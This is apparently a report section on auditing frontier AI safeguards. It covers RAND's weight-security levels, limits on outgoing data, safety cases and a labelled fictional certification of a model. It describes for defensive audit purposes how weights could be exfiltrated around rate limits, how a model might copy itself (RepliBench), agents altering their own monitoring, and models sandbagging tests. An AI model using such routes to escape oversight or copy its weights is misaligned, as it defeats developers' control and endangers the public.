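A low overall rate of false alarms can hide a heavy burden on a small profession. Suppose virologists send 10,000 of a service's 10 million requests, and the classifier wrongly blocks half of the virologists' requests. Those 5,000 errors are only 0.05% of all requests, but the service would be almost useless to virologists. An auditor should therefore measure false alarms separately for the professions most likely to trigger them, using questions that people in those professions actually ask.

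Vetted access can reduce this problem. Marshall and colleagues class 149 of their 398 harmful requests as research that verified scientists should be able to discuss with a model, and would withhold answers to the other 249 from almost everyone. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, also recommends vetted access, with extra oversight to compensate for the looser limits. The oversight matters because checking someone's employer cannot establish what they intend to do. All five cases of potentially dangerous work that Anthropic reported in September involved researchers.

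Vetted access for scientists, like the restricted cyber programmes, tends to favour well-known institutions over people who work alone. An auditor could check how many legitimate applicants a programme rejects, how long the rest wait for access, and whether it admits anyone it shouldn't. GovAI's report also recommends that developers report on their safeguards separately for each main way they offer a model.

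## Auditing protection against theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the safeguards on the developer's servers and gets a model that was expensive to train but is cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train but less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run. It also reports that at least one leading model of its time, and arguably two, leaked irreversibly.

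Weights can leave a company by three routes. Outsiders can break into its network or buildings. Insiders, such as employees and contractors, can copy weights they already have access to, perhaps for money or under threat. The model could also copy its own weights if it runs as an agent with tools that can access them. These routes overlap, because outsiders often steal an insider's password, and an agent working inside the company starts with some of an insider's access. RAND lists 38 methods that could contribute to a theft, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and says that attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets.

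### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, then defined five security levels by the strength of the attacker each should resist. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should resist | Typical controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, standard commercial security products, a log of access |
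| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes copying harder, well-funded attack exercises |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use |
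| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers |

RAND's security levels don't require protection against insiders until SL3, so a company at SL2 could keep out most professional hackers and still lose its weights to a disgruntled engineer. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

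The higher levels also require more independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It describes systems at the first four levels as "likely" to stop their attackers, but says only that one could plausibly claim that an SL5 system would stop most of its attackers.

### From a scale to a list of controls

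RAND did not intend the security levels in its 2024 report as a complete standard or a compliance scheme, so an auditor could not have certified a company as "SL3" from that report alone. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST, and estimates that a company could introduce them within six to 12 months.

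Signatories of the EU Code must plan for outside criminals and insiders. These are largely the attackers that RAND's security level 3 (SL3) is meant to stop, so an auditor could use RAND's list to check whether a signatory's measures match its stated goal.

Developers' own commitments are often harder to audit. OpenAI promises "appropriate" security for a model rated High, so the auditor has to work out which attackers the security must stop and which controls that requires. Google DeepMind prefers less costly security against manipulation risks, which is reasonable for a model with no other dangerous ability. But if the model can also attack networks, the company has to protect it against thieves who would want that ability.

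*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an early draft of a standard for the highest level, written by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, governments and data-centre companies. It describes controls that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and more secure chips. The draft would put the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that itself has no outside connection. Only approved and digitally signed software could run there, and nobody could enter alone.

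### The audit in order

The auditor first lists every copy of the weights, because one forgotten copy can make protecting the others useless. RAND distinguishes five settings to cover: training, research, the company's own use, public access through an interface, and installation at another organisation. The auditor also has to look for backups and intermediate versions saved during training. According to *Security*, a 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. The auditor should therefore search the company's storage for very large files and compare the results with the company's list.

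For each copy, the auditor then lists everyone who can reach it, including engineers who work with the weights, administrators who could give themselves access, and any cloud-provider staff who maintain the machines. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Part of the disagreement disappears if researchers can run experiments through software that does not let them copy the files, because far more people can then use the weights than can take them.

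The auditor next checks that the required controls exist, which reading a policy cannot establish. For example, if the company says that two people must approve access to the weights, the auditor can ask an engineer to try to gain access alone and watch whether the system refuses.

The auditor then checks whether the controls worked over a period, such as six months, because a company can put its controls in order just before a visit. Useful records include approvals, software updates, staff departures and when the company closed former employees' accounts.

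The auditor then commissions an attack exercise. At SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded elite team from outside the company, with access to the design and code of the systems it attacks. The exercise should include attempts that start from an insider's position. SL4 adds manual and automated attempts to steal the weights. The team can try to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights, so that a successful exercise does not create another copy of a dangerous model.

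After the exercise, the auditor knows exactly what the attackers did and can check the logs to see whether the company recorded it and responded. The auditor can also check whether the company would have met its legal deadline for reporting a theft. A log without suspicious entries is weak evidence that no real theft took place. RAND notes that most advanced attackers remain undiscovered for years. An intruder with enough access might also alter the log, so at SL4 hardware protects the monitoring records.

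The last step covers suppliers, who may have access to the company's systems without being on its staff list. Thiergart and colleagues ask for an inventory of direct suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, with regular reviews and equivalent security duties for subcontractors. They also want companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, to confirm that the security features work. More simply, an auditor can also compare the supplier accounts that are still active with the contracts that have ended.

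### Design, operation and attack evidence

These steps produce different kinds of evidence. Suppose a company requires a second person to approve every session in which someone could copy the weights. The rule, the software settings and a demonstration are design evidence. They can show that the control would work if people used it as intended, but not whether managers switched it off when deadlines were close.

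Operation evidence comes from the records. Suppose there were 2,000 such sessions in six months, and the auditor picks 60 at random and finds a second approval for all of them. If 5% of the sessions had lacked one, a clean sample would have been unlikely:

*0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046*

The auditor could therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the sessions lacked approval. But that could still leave nearly 100 unapproved sessions out of 2,000, and a thief may need only one. Sampling is suitable for controls whose occasional failure does little harm, such as annual security training. For access to the weights, the auditor should use software to check all 2,000 records, then investigate every exception.

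Attack exercises can show how the defences perform against people trying to beat them. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the defences are sound. If each exercise were an independent trial with the same chance of success, one failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 95%, and three failures would rule out only those above 63%. A description of how far the team got and which defences stopped it is therefore more useful than the result alone.

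The exercise will also be much smaller than the strongest attacks. Ten testers working for three months provide 2.5 person-years. Thiergart and colleagues assume that an SL5 attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Over two years, that would be 2,000 person-years, or 800 times as much. Giving the testers access to the code and an ordinary employee's account partly makes up for this, because they can skip work that a real attacker would have to do, but they will still lack secret methods that only an intelligence agency has.

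The evidence also covers only the sites and copies of the weights that the auditor examined, so the certificate should name them. A company might have excellent records and a strong result from an attack exercise at its main data centre, while the auditor has neither reviewed the records nor tested the defences for a research copy held elsewhere.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An attacker who has defeated the other defences still has to get a very large file out. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it depends on the speed of the connection:

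*at 10 megabits a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days*

*at 1 gigabit a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours*

A company can limit the total rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The limit works whatever method the attacker uses. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connections. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software. They also want companies to run regular tests in which someone tries to get data out.

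The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in time to stop it. If a company took three days to notice, a thief could copy about a third of the weights over the slower connection, or the whole file more than 30 times over the faster one.

An auditor has to check the combined limit on how fast data can leave through all network connections. If 20 connections each allowed 10 megabits a second, an attacker could send a different part of a one-terabyte weights file through each and finish in about 11 hours. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which can easily hold a terabyte, so the company needs searches and supervision at the door.

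Compression weakens the protection, because an attacker willing to accept a somewhat less capable model could shrink the weights before sending them. If the compressed file were a quarter of the original size (an invented figure), sending it at 10 megabits a second would take about 2.3 days. An auditor should therefore calculate the transfer time for the smallest version of the model that would still be dangerous. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers several responses, including making weights harder to compress and adding hidden marks, which would help investigators trace a stolen copy but would not prevent the theft.

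Compression can also help the defender, because ordinary text usually shrinks more than weights do. A 10-megabit-per-second connection can carry roughly 200,000 English words a second, at about six bytes per word. If the company could compress its model's answers to a tenth of their size, it could serve the same customers at 1 megabit a second. Stealing the uncompressed weights would then take about 93 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the most capable models send only a few bits of guidance to a weaker model, which writes the full answer.

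RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and seriously harm legitimate users. Whether the limits are practical probably depends on the product. A model that sends text to a few thousand employees needs little outgoing capacity, but a public service that produces video for millions of people may need more than enough for a thief to copy out the weights. The company running such a service could still limit the connection between the machines that hold the language model and those that produce the video.

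### A model that copies itself

A running model does not automatically have access to the file that contains its weights. To copy itself, it would have to find the file through its tools, get it past the company's defences and run it somewhere else. It would then need money or computing power to keep the copy running.

RepliBench, a set of tests by the UK's AISI, measures the separate skills a model would need to replicate itself. The tasks cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. Some involve buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing financial services' identity checks. AISI runs them in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

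The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations of self-replication. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The strongest models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. At the time, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence that any had tried to copy itself spontaneously.

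An average of 60% on separate tasks does not mean that a model could copy itself in 60% of attempts. If it had to complete four independent stages and succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would finish about 13% of its attempts:

*0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13*

The true figure could be lower, because the test tasks are simplified and a real attempt would also have to go unnoticed. It could be higher if the model could retry the stages where it failed.

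Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. UK AISI says that a model that cannot perform the component tasks probably cannot copy itself, but that success on all of them would not guarantee that it can. A certifier could have used low scores to argue that the models of 2023 probably could not copy themselves. That argument would be much harder to defend today, especially for the Astra models, which can move through a hardened company network once they have access to it.

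The results are also weak evidence about a particular developer's defences. In AISI's first tests, models could already copy weights out of systems with simple security, but a frontier developer should have much stronger protection. A more useful test for a certificate would run the model as an agent in a replica of the developer's network, with a dummy weights file. To measure the defences against a capable attacker, testers could instruct the model to take the file. To measure the model's own tendency to steal weights, they could separately give it ordinary work and see whether it tried to take the file without instructions.

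Many defences work against both people and models. A hardware limit on outgoing data, for example, slows down an AI agent as well as a spy. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as an insider threat and expect their protections against states to cover much of the danger. But their first draft contains no measures specific to such models. An auditor would therefore need to add checks, such as whether an agent can approve its own access requests or change the software that monitors it.

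### Whether a company can resist a leading state

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Its experts disagreed more about the top two levels than about the lower ones. At the extremes, some thought that SL3 controls would stop every attacker, and others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Past breaches support the pessimists. RAND's examples of breached organisations include American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. RAND also cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The most successful operations may never become public, so the known cases probably understate what states can do.

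The SL5 Task Force is more hopeful and wants to make SL5 available to developers by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could activate it within six months of deciding to. It planned to build a prototype data centre with frontier developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

Some of the obstacles may be beyond a private company's control. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial AI chips lack some of the protections they want, and new hardware features take years to develop. They also leave open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach that level. He also warns that AI will increasingly strengthen less well-resourced attackers too.

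The hopeful view is most convincing for a model that a company uses only internally, because it can run on an isolated network, and carrying a terabyte out of a guarded building is harder than getting a small piece of malicious software in. The pessimists have the better case for a product on the internet. RAND did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

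For now, an auditor could reasonably certify that a company meets a list of SL3 controls, but should state that the certificate does not cover top-priority attacks by leading states. The auditor would also need to consider the company's own government. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services are willing to act against organisations on their own soil.

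### When dangerous abilities spread without a theft

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, and the developer can no longer enforce its safeguards on every copy, as Microsoft and NVIDIA point out in a paper covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, calls the safeguards of open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

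A certificate against theft therefore protects the public from a dangerous ability only until an open model has the same ability. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a gap of four months on a set of standard tests and eight months on METR's time horizons. The delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". If a new model could find serious flaws in hospital software, for example, even four months would let hospitals fix many of them.

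Banning open models would extend the delay, but would also take useful tools away from defenders. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to ban open models, according to CBS News. They acknowledged that these models carry risks, but argued that defenders need AI comparable to what attackers use. Hugging Face's experience after the July attack supports their argument, but it concerns cyber defence, so it is weaker evidence for publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

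A competitor can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. Senior American officials described this as "stealing" after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. But Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

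A limit on outgoing data offers little protection against distillation, because the copier wants the answers the company sells. RAND's SL3 controls include a limit on how much one account can use the model, but a determined copier could spread its requests over many accounts. An auditor can check how the company looks for such groups. The auditor should also state whether "theft" in the certificate includes distillation, since a buyer might assume it does.

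Outsiders can also obtain the methods a company used to build its model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes 44 ways in which these methods could leak and proposes a separate scale of five security levels for protecting them. Unlike weights, this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone could pass on an important idea in a short conversation. A rival with enough computing power might then train a model with similar dangerous abilities without stealing the original weights.

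## Reaching a verdict and keeping the certificate valid

The tests give a certifier findings in different forms, such as success rates, hours of work, points on an attitude scale and a list of missing controls. To reach one decision, the certifier needs an argument that connects each finding to the certificate's claims. Other dangerous industries write this argument down as a safety case.

### Claim, argument and evidence

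According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own". The evidence might be that the model failed all 12 attempts on a cyber range. The argument is the set of reasons why those failures support the claim: the range resembles real networks, the testers spent as much on computing as an attacker could, and the model did not underperform on purpose. If any of those reasons is false, the claim may be wrong even if the score is accurate.

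The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber-attack, without explaining how the evidence supports the claim.

Writers of safety cases divide a large claim into smaller ones that someone can check. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the main claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a class of risk above a set limit. It depends on three others:

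- The assistant can add to this risk only by helping novices along one particular path.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the company follows its policies, this help will not push the risk over the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

A certifier should question the first of these especially hard, because accepting it means dismissing all expert attackers and every other path to the harm. The second depends on further claims, such as that the test requests resemble what attackers would ask and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

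At its lowest level, this case contains 11 claims. If a certifier were 95% confident in each, and the claims were independent, its confidence that all of them were true would be much lower:

*0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57*

With 99% confidence in each, the result would be about 90%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to use such estimates to work out confidence in the main claim. The risk may still be below the limit when one claim is false, if the company left a wide margin elsewhere, so the 57% is not the probability that the risk is below the limit. But it is a good reason to look for the weakest claim before gathering more evidence for the strongest.

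Frontier developers have only begun to work this way. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November it had introduced them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Customers don't yet benefit much. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that developers don't give customers safety cases for the underlying models, which customers could use to argue that their own products are safe.

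Safety engineers use "paper safety" to describe a safety case that merely approves a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases risk this because they concentrate on release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a lack of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. A fuller case for an AI model would cover earlier choices, such as whether to change its training to limit its knowledge of weapons. A certifier who arrives shortly before release can only check the records of those choices, so the certifier should be appointed much earlier.

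Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has the more basic objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects". He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. People who have to argue that a model is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. A certifier could reduce this danger by asking someone else to write the best case against certification. Feakins and colleagues note that the British Ministry of Defence rejected such "risk cases", but these were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weak evidence against using both together.

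### Ability, safeguards or access

A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards stop people from misusing the ability, or that only suitable people have access to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the first argument an inability case and treats access limits as one of the measures in a control case.

The inability argument is the most robust. If a model cannot help with a weapon, the developer does not depend on classifiers, and even a thief gains little until someone improves the stolen copy. The safeguards argument holds only while the developer keeps repairing its defences and protecting the weights. The access argument needs reliable ways to vet users and keep everyone else out.

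*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds the argument that a capable model can be trusted not to cause harm. This argument gives limited assurance against misuse, because an attacker can deceive a well-behaved model or retrain a stolen one.

### Why a good result cannot offset a bad one

Averaging marks across the four risk areas can hide a serious weakness in one of them. A model with marks of 95, 95, 95 and 15 out of 100 would average 75, which sounds acceptable, but it would have little protection against catastrophe in the fourth area, and attackers would choose that one. If the four areas added 2, 2, 2 and 200 expected deaths a year, eliminating the risk in the first three would still leave 200.

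It is safer to require a separate pass in each area than to let lower risk in one offset higher risk in another. Some offsetting would be reasonable if the risk estimates were reliable, since society cares about total harm. A developer that prevented 50 expected deaths from cyber-attacks might then ask to be allowed 10 more from biological weapons. But such estimates can be wrong by a factor of 100, and nobody knows how to convert the harm from persuasion into deaths.

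When the evidence is unclear, the developer should bear the burden of proof, because it wants the certificate, controls most of the evidence and profits from the release. If the certifier had to prove danger, developers would have a reason to run weak tests, such as trials too small to detect a real effect.

The certifier can't require the developer to prove that harm is impossible, because no test could prove that, so no model would ever pass. Before testing, the certifier has to set a limit on risk and decide how confident it must be that the model stays within it. If a developer falls short, the certifier has to tell it what further evidence would settle the question.

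### One model through every area

Suppose that Norvane, a fictional company, wants a certificate for Osprey 4.2, a fictional model. All the figures are invented.

| Area | Requirement fixed before testing | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Useful new help in fewer than 10% of conversations with cleared experts | 0 of 60 | Below threshold |
| Chemical | Solves fewer than 20% of design problems with harmless compounds | 6 of 100 | Below threshold |
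| Biological | Raises novices' success rate by less than 5 percentage points | 8% with the model and 5% without it, 300 people per group | Uncertain |
| Cyber: ability | Completes fewer than 10% of attacks on a hardened range | 9 of 12 | Above threshold |
| Cyber: safeguards | Experts need at least 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and Norvane stops its use within 6 hours | 310 hours to find, 4 hours to stop | Requirement met |
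| Persuasion | No agreed limit | 12 points after a conversation, 2 points six months later | Reported only |
| Theft of weights | All 262 controls on RAND's SL3 list | 261 in place | One open finding |

The nuclear test produced no useful answer in 60 conversations, so the certifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of conversations like these would produce one. It accepts the inability argument for both nuclear and chemical weapons.

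In biology, the best estimate is that Osprey raises novices' success rate by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7. A rule set in advance requires the whole interval to lie below the limit of 5, so the certifier treats Osprey as if it had crossed the threshold. If the estimate stayed at 3 points, Norvane would need almost 1,200 people per group to bring the top of the interval down to 5.

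Norvane decides to limit access instead of running another trial. It will block advanced laboratory biology for the public and allow it for 40 vetted institutions. The certifier cannot accept this based on the vetting alone, because a classifier does the blocking. The certifier therefore commissions 400 hours of attacks by experts, who find no universal jailbreak.

Osprey is clearly above the cyber threshold, so that part of the case depends on safeguards, which meet the requirement. The open security finding is serious because two administrators could copy a backup of the weights without anyone else's approval. A thief with that backup would have a model that completes three-quarters of its attacks on a hardened network, with no classifiers to stop it. Norvane points out that it has 99.6% of the controls in place, but that doesn't remove this risk.

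The certifier refuses to issue any certificate until Norvane takes the backup offline. Norvane does so the same day and promises to install the missing approval control within 30 days. Someone who took no part in the tests then reviews the whole case and approves a conditional certificate.

### What the certificate would state

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Version covered | Osprey 4.2, build 17, on Norvane's website and business interface, with web search, a code tool and the safeguards in use on 20 February 2027. |
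| Tests | We tested a version without refusals for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber ability. We attacked the complete product's biology and cyber safeguards. We audited the sites listed in the annex against RAND's SL3 controls. |
| Findings | Osprey was below the nuclear and chemical thresholds and above the cyber threshold. We could not show that it was below the biological threshold. |
| Assurance level | AAL-2. We relied on samples of Norvane's records and assumed that Norvane was not trying to deceive us. |
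| Conditions | Norvane keeps advanced biology closed to all but 40 vetted institutions, keeps the backup offline until it installs the missing control, does so by 31 March 2027, and stops any universal jailbreak within 6 hours of its first use. |
| Expiry | 31 August 2027, or immediately if Norvane breaks a condition. |
| Not claimed | We do not claim that Osprey is safe in general. We did not test radiological weapons, set a limit on persuasion, or assess protection against top-priority attacks by leading states. |

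A marketing department would probably want something shorter. An accurate short version would be: "Osprey 4.2 holds a conditional certificate until 31 August 2027. It has dangerous cyber abilities, which Norvane must control through safeguards, and its effect on biological risk is uncertain." The claim "Osprey 4.2 is certified safe against CBRN and cyber misuse" would be misleading because it includes radiological weapons, which nobody tested, hides the doubt about biology, and implies that Osprey is poor at cyber-attacks.

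A subtler example is "An independent trial found no significant evidence that Osprey helps novices with biological work." The sentence is true, because the confidence interval includes zero, but readers would take it as reassurance even though the interval also includes an effect above the limit. A better version would be "In a trial of 600 people, those with Osprey succeeded 3 percentage points more often, and the trial could not rule out an increase of 7 points, which is above our limit of 5."

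### The full report and the public one

The full report would contain everything another expert needs to check the verdict. Norvane's board and the regulator should receive it. The public version has to leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the dangerous questions and their answers, working jailbreaks, unrepaired software flaws, the location of the backup, and the names of people who can reach it. Some of these can be published later. For example, a general description of the fault in the approval system would do little harm once Norvane has fixed it.

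The verdict for each area, the number of open findings, the conditions and the confidence intervals should always be public. If Norvane asks to remove the sentence about the backup on security grounds, the certifier could replace it with: "One serious finding about access to a copy of the weights remains open. Norvane has taken the copy offline, and the regulator has the details." This would let customers know that the audit found a problem while giving a thief almost no useful information.

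Companies may try to use redaction to hide unfavourable findings, and they can often find a plausible security reason. One check is to ask whether the company would have removed the same detail from a good result. If Norvane publishes the 310 hours for its cyber safeguards, it could not easily claim that 12 hours would have been too dangerous to publish. The certifier should also record every audit it begins, so that a company cannot commission three and publish only the best.

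Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors before publication. That is fair, but the certifier should keep each draft and the company's comments, because a change presented as a correction can also soften a conclusion.

Anthropic's proposed federal framework would have the outside evaluator publish a judgement on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final text of California's SB 813, as posted on GovBuddy, has a weaker rule for IVOs' yearly reports. IVOs may remove trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns permit and keep the original for five years. Officials could examine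 these records if they later suspected abuse.

### When to test again

Because a model and its setting can change soon after the tests, the certifier should list in advance the events that require new ones:

| Event | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Norvane replaces Osprey 4.2 with 4.3 | A sample from every ability test, and the full set if scores rise |
| New tools | Osprey gets software for designing proteins | Biological and chemical ability |
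| Further training | Norvane trains Osprey on security work | Cyber ability and refusals |
| Wider access | The 40 vetted institutions become 400 | Vetting, account checks and monitoring |
| Incident | Someone posts a universal jailbreak online | Safeguards and the speed of repair |
| Better elicitation | Researchers double a similar model's score with a new method | Every finding that depended on a low score |

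Better elicitation is easy to overlook because Norvane has not changed anything. But it could reveal an ability that Osprey had all along, in which case the certificate would have been wrong from the day the certifier signed it.

OpenAI has accepted some similar triggers under EU rules. It will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and will revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But OpenAI decides when these triggers apply, and a company has an interest in judging a change to be minor. Norvane should therefore tell its certifier about every change, including those it considers minor.

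### Annual audits and continuous monitoring

An annual audit alone would miss most of these events. If Norvane updated Osprey every two weeks, it would produce 26 versions a year, and the audit might examine one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically examine what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture, and review new releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor what changes quickly, such as the model's answers and the settings of the system around it.

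For Osprey, the software could check every hour that customers receive build 17, that the classifiers are running, and that they still block a fixed set of harmful requests. It would quickly detect if an engineer switched off a classifier during a busy period and forgot to restore it. It could not detect whether staff are afraid to report problems or whether a threshold has become too lenient, so the annual audit would still be needed.

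Monitoring also creates a weakness. Barrett and colleagues warn that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can themselves lead to harm. An intruder who controlled the certifier's connection to Norvane might use it to fake reassuring results or reach the model. The certifier should therefore receive records from the monitoring software without being able to change anything in Norvane's systems.

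### Suspension and withdrawal

A certifier should suspend a certificate when it seriously doubts the verdict, and the suspension should be quick and easy to reverse. If Norvane had not installed the approval control by 31 March, the certificate would lapse, and nobody would have to prove that a theft was likely. If researchers published a new elicitation method for chemistry, the certifier could suspend only the chemical finding until it had repeated the tests. It should publish the date of the suspension and the reason for it immediately, since customers may be relying on the old verdict.

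The certifier withdraws a certificate when the company cannot or will not meet the requirements, or has deceived the certifier. If Norvane had secretly given the testers a weaker model, correcting that one problem would not be enough, because the certifier could no longer trust the records behind its other findings.

Neither step would take Osprey off the market unless a law made the certificate a condition of sale or contracts let customers leave. An immediate shutdown could harm people, for example if hospitals use Osprey to defend their networks. A regulator could order Norvane to disable the dangerous functions first and give essential users time to switch.

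A certifier can also lose its status. SB 813 requires California to develop procedures for suspending an IVO that consider factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. It does not state what happens to the audits a suspended IVO has already completed. A sensible rule would require another auditor to review them, starting with those for the most dangerous models.

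### What aviation shows

Aviation has decades of experience with keeping certificates valid. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that AI regulation should be modelled on agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). His list of risks for compulsory testing includes cyber-attacks and biological weapons, but not persuasion.

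The FAA issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, and each aircraft built to that design needs its own certificate of airworthiness. A manufacturer that changes the design needs further approval, and a very extensive change requires a new type certificate. When a fault appears in service, the FAA can order every operator to inspect or repair the aircraft, or can ground the whole fleet. The system works well largely because manufacturers and airlines must keep reporting faults after certification, so a problem on one aircraft can lead to repairs on thousands.

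The Boeing 737 MAX shows where the system can fail. Boeing had the aircraft certified as a change to the 737, a design the FAA had first approved in 1967. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and its employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and later than several other countries' regulators.

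An AI certifier could make the same mistake by treating Osprey 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 as small changes to a model it had already approved. It should repeat the full set of tests every so often, even if no single update seems to justify them.

Aviation certification is also slow. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX after Boeing applied, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. Such long reviews are practical for a design that will fly for decades, but an AI model may be obsolete within a year. The FAA also understands well how wings and engines fail, and most aircraft faults do not come from an opponent who studies the defences. AI certifiers can copy aviation's reporting duties and its power to ground a whole fleet, but they will have to reach decisions in weeks, with less understanding of what they are certifying.

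### Whether a certificate should protect against lawsuits

Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, would have had to plan for risks that included cyber-attacks, CBRN weapons, "malign persuasion" and the exfiltration of models. In the March 2025 version, certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage from the model, except in cases of intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

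Supporters of California's Senate Bill 813 wanted to give companies a reason to accept outside checks voluntarily. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that the bill would reward cooperation and early action and make the law more predictable for developers.

The Judiciary Committee's analysis objected that a certified company would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. It gave the example of a firm that notices serious faults in certified software for self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the firm or the developer. Certifiers competing for clients might also lower their standards, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

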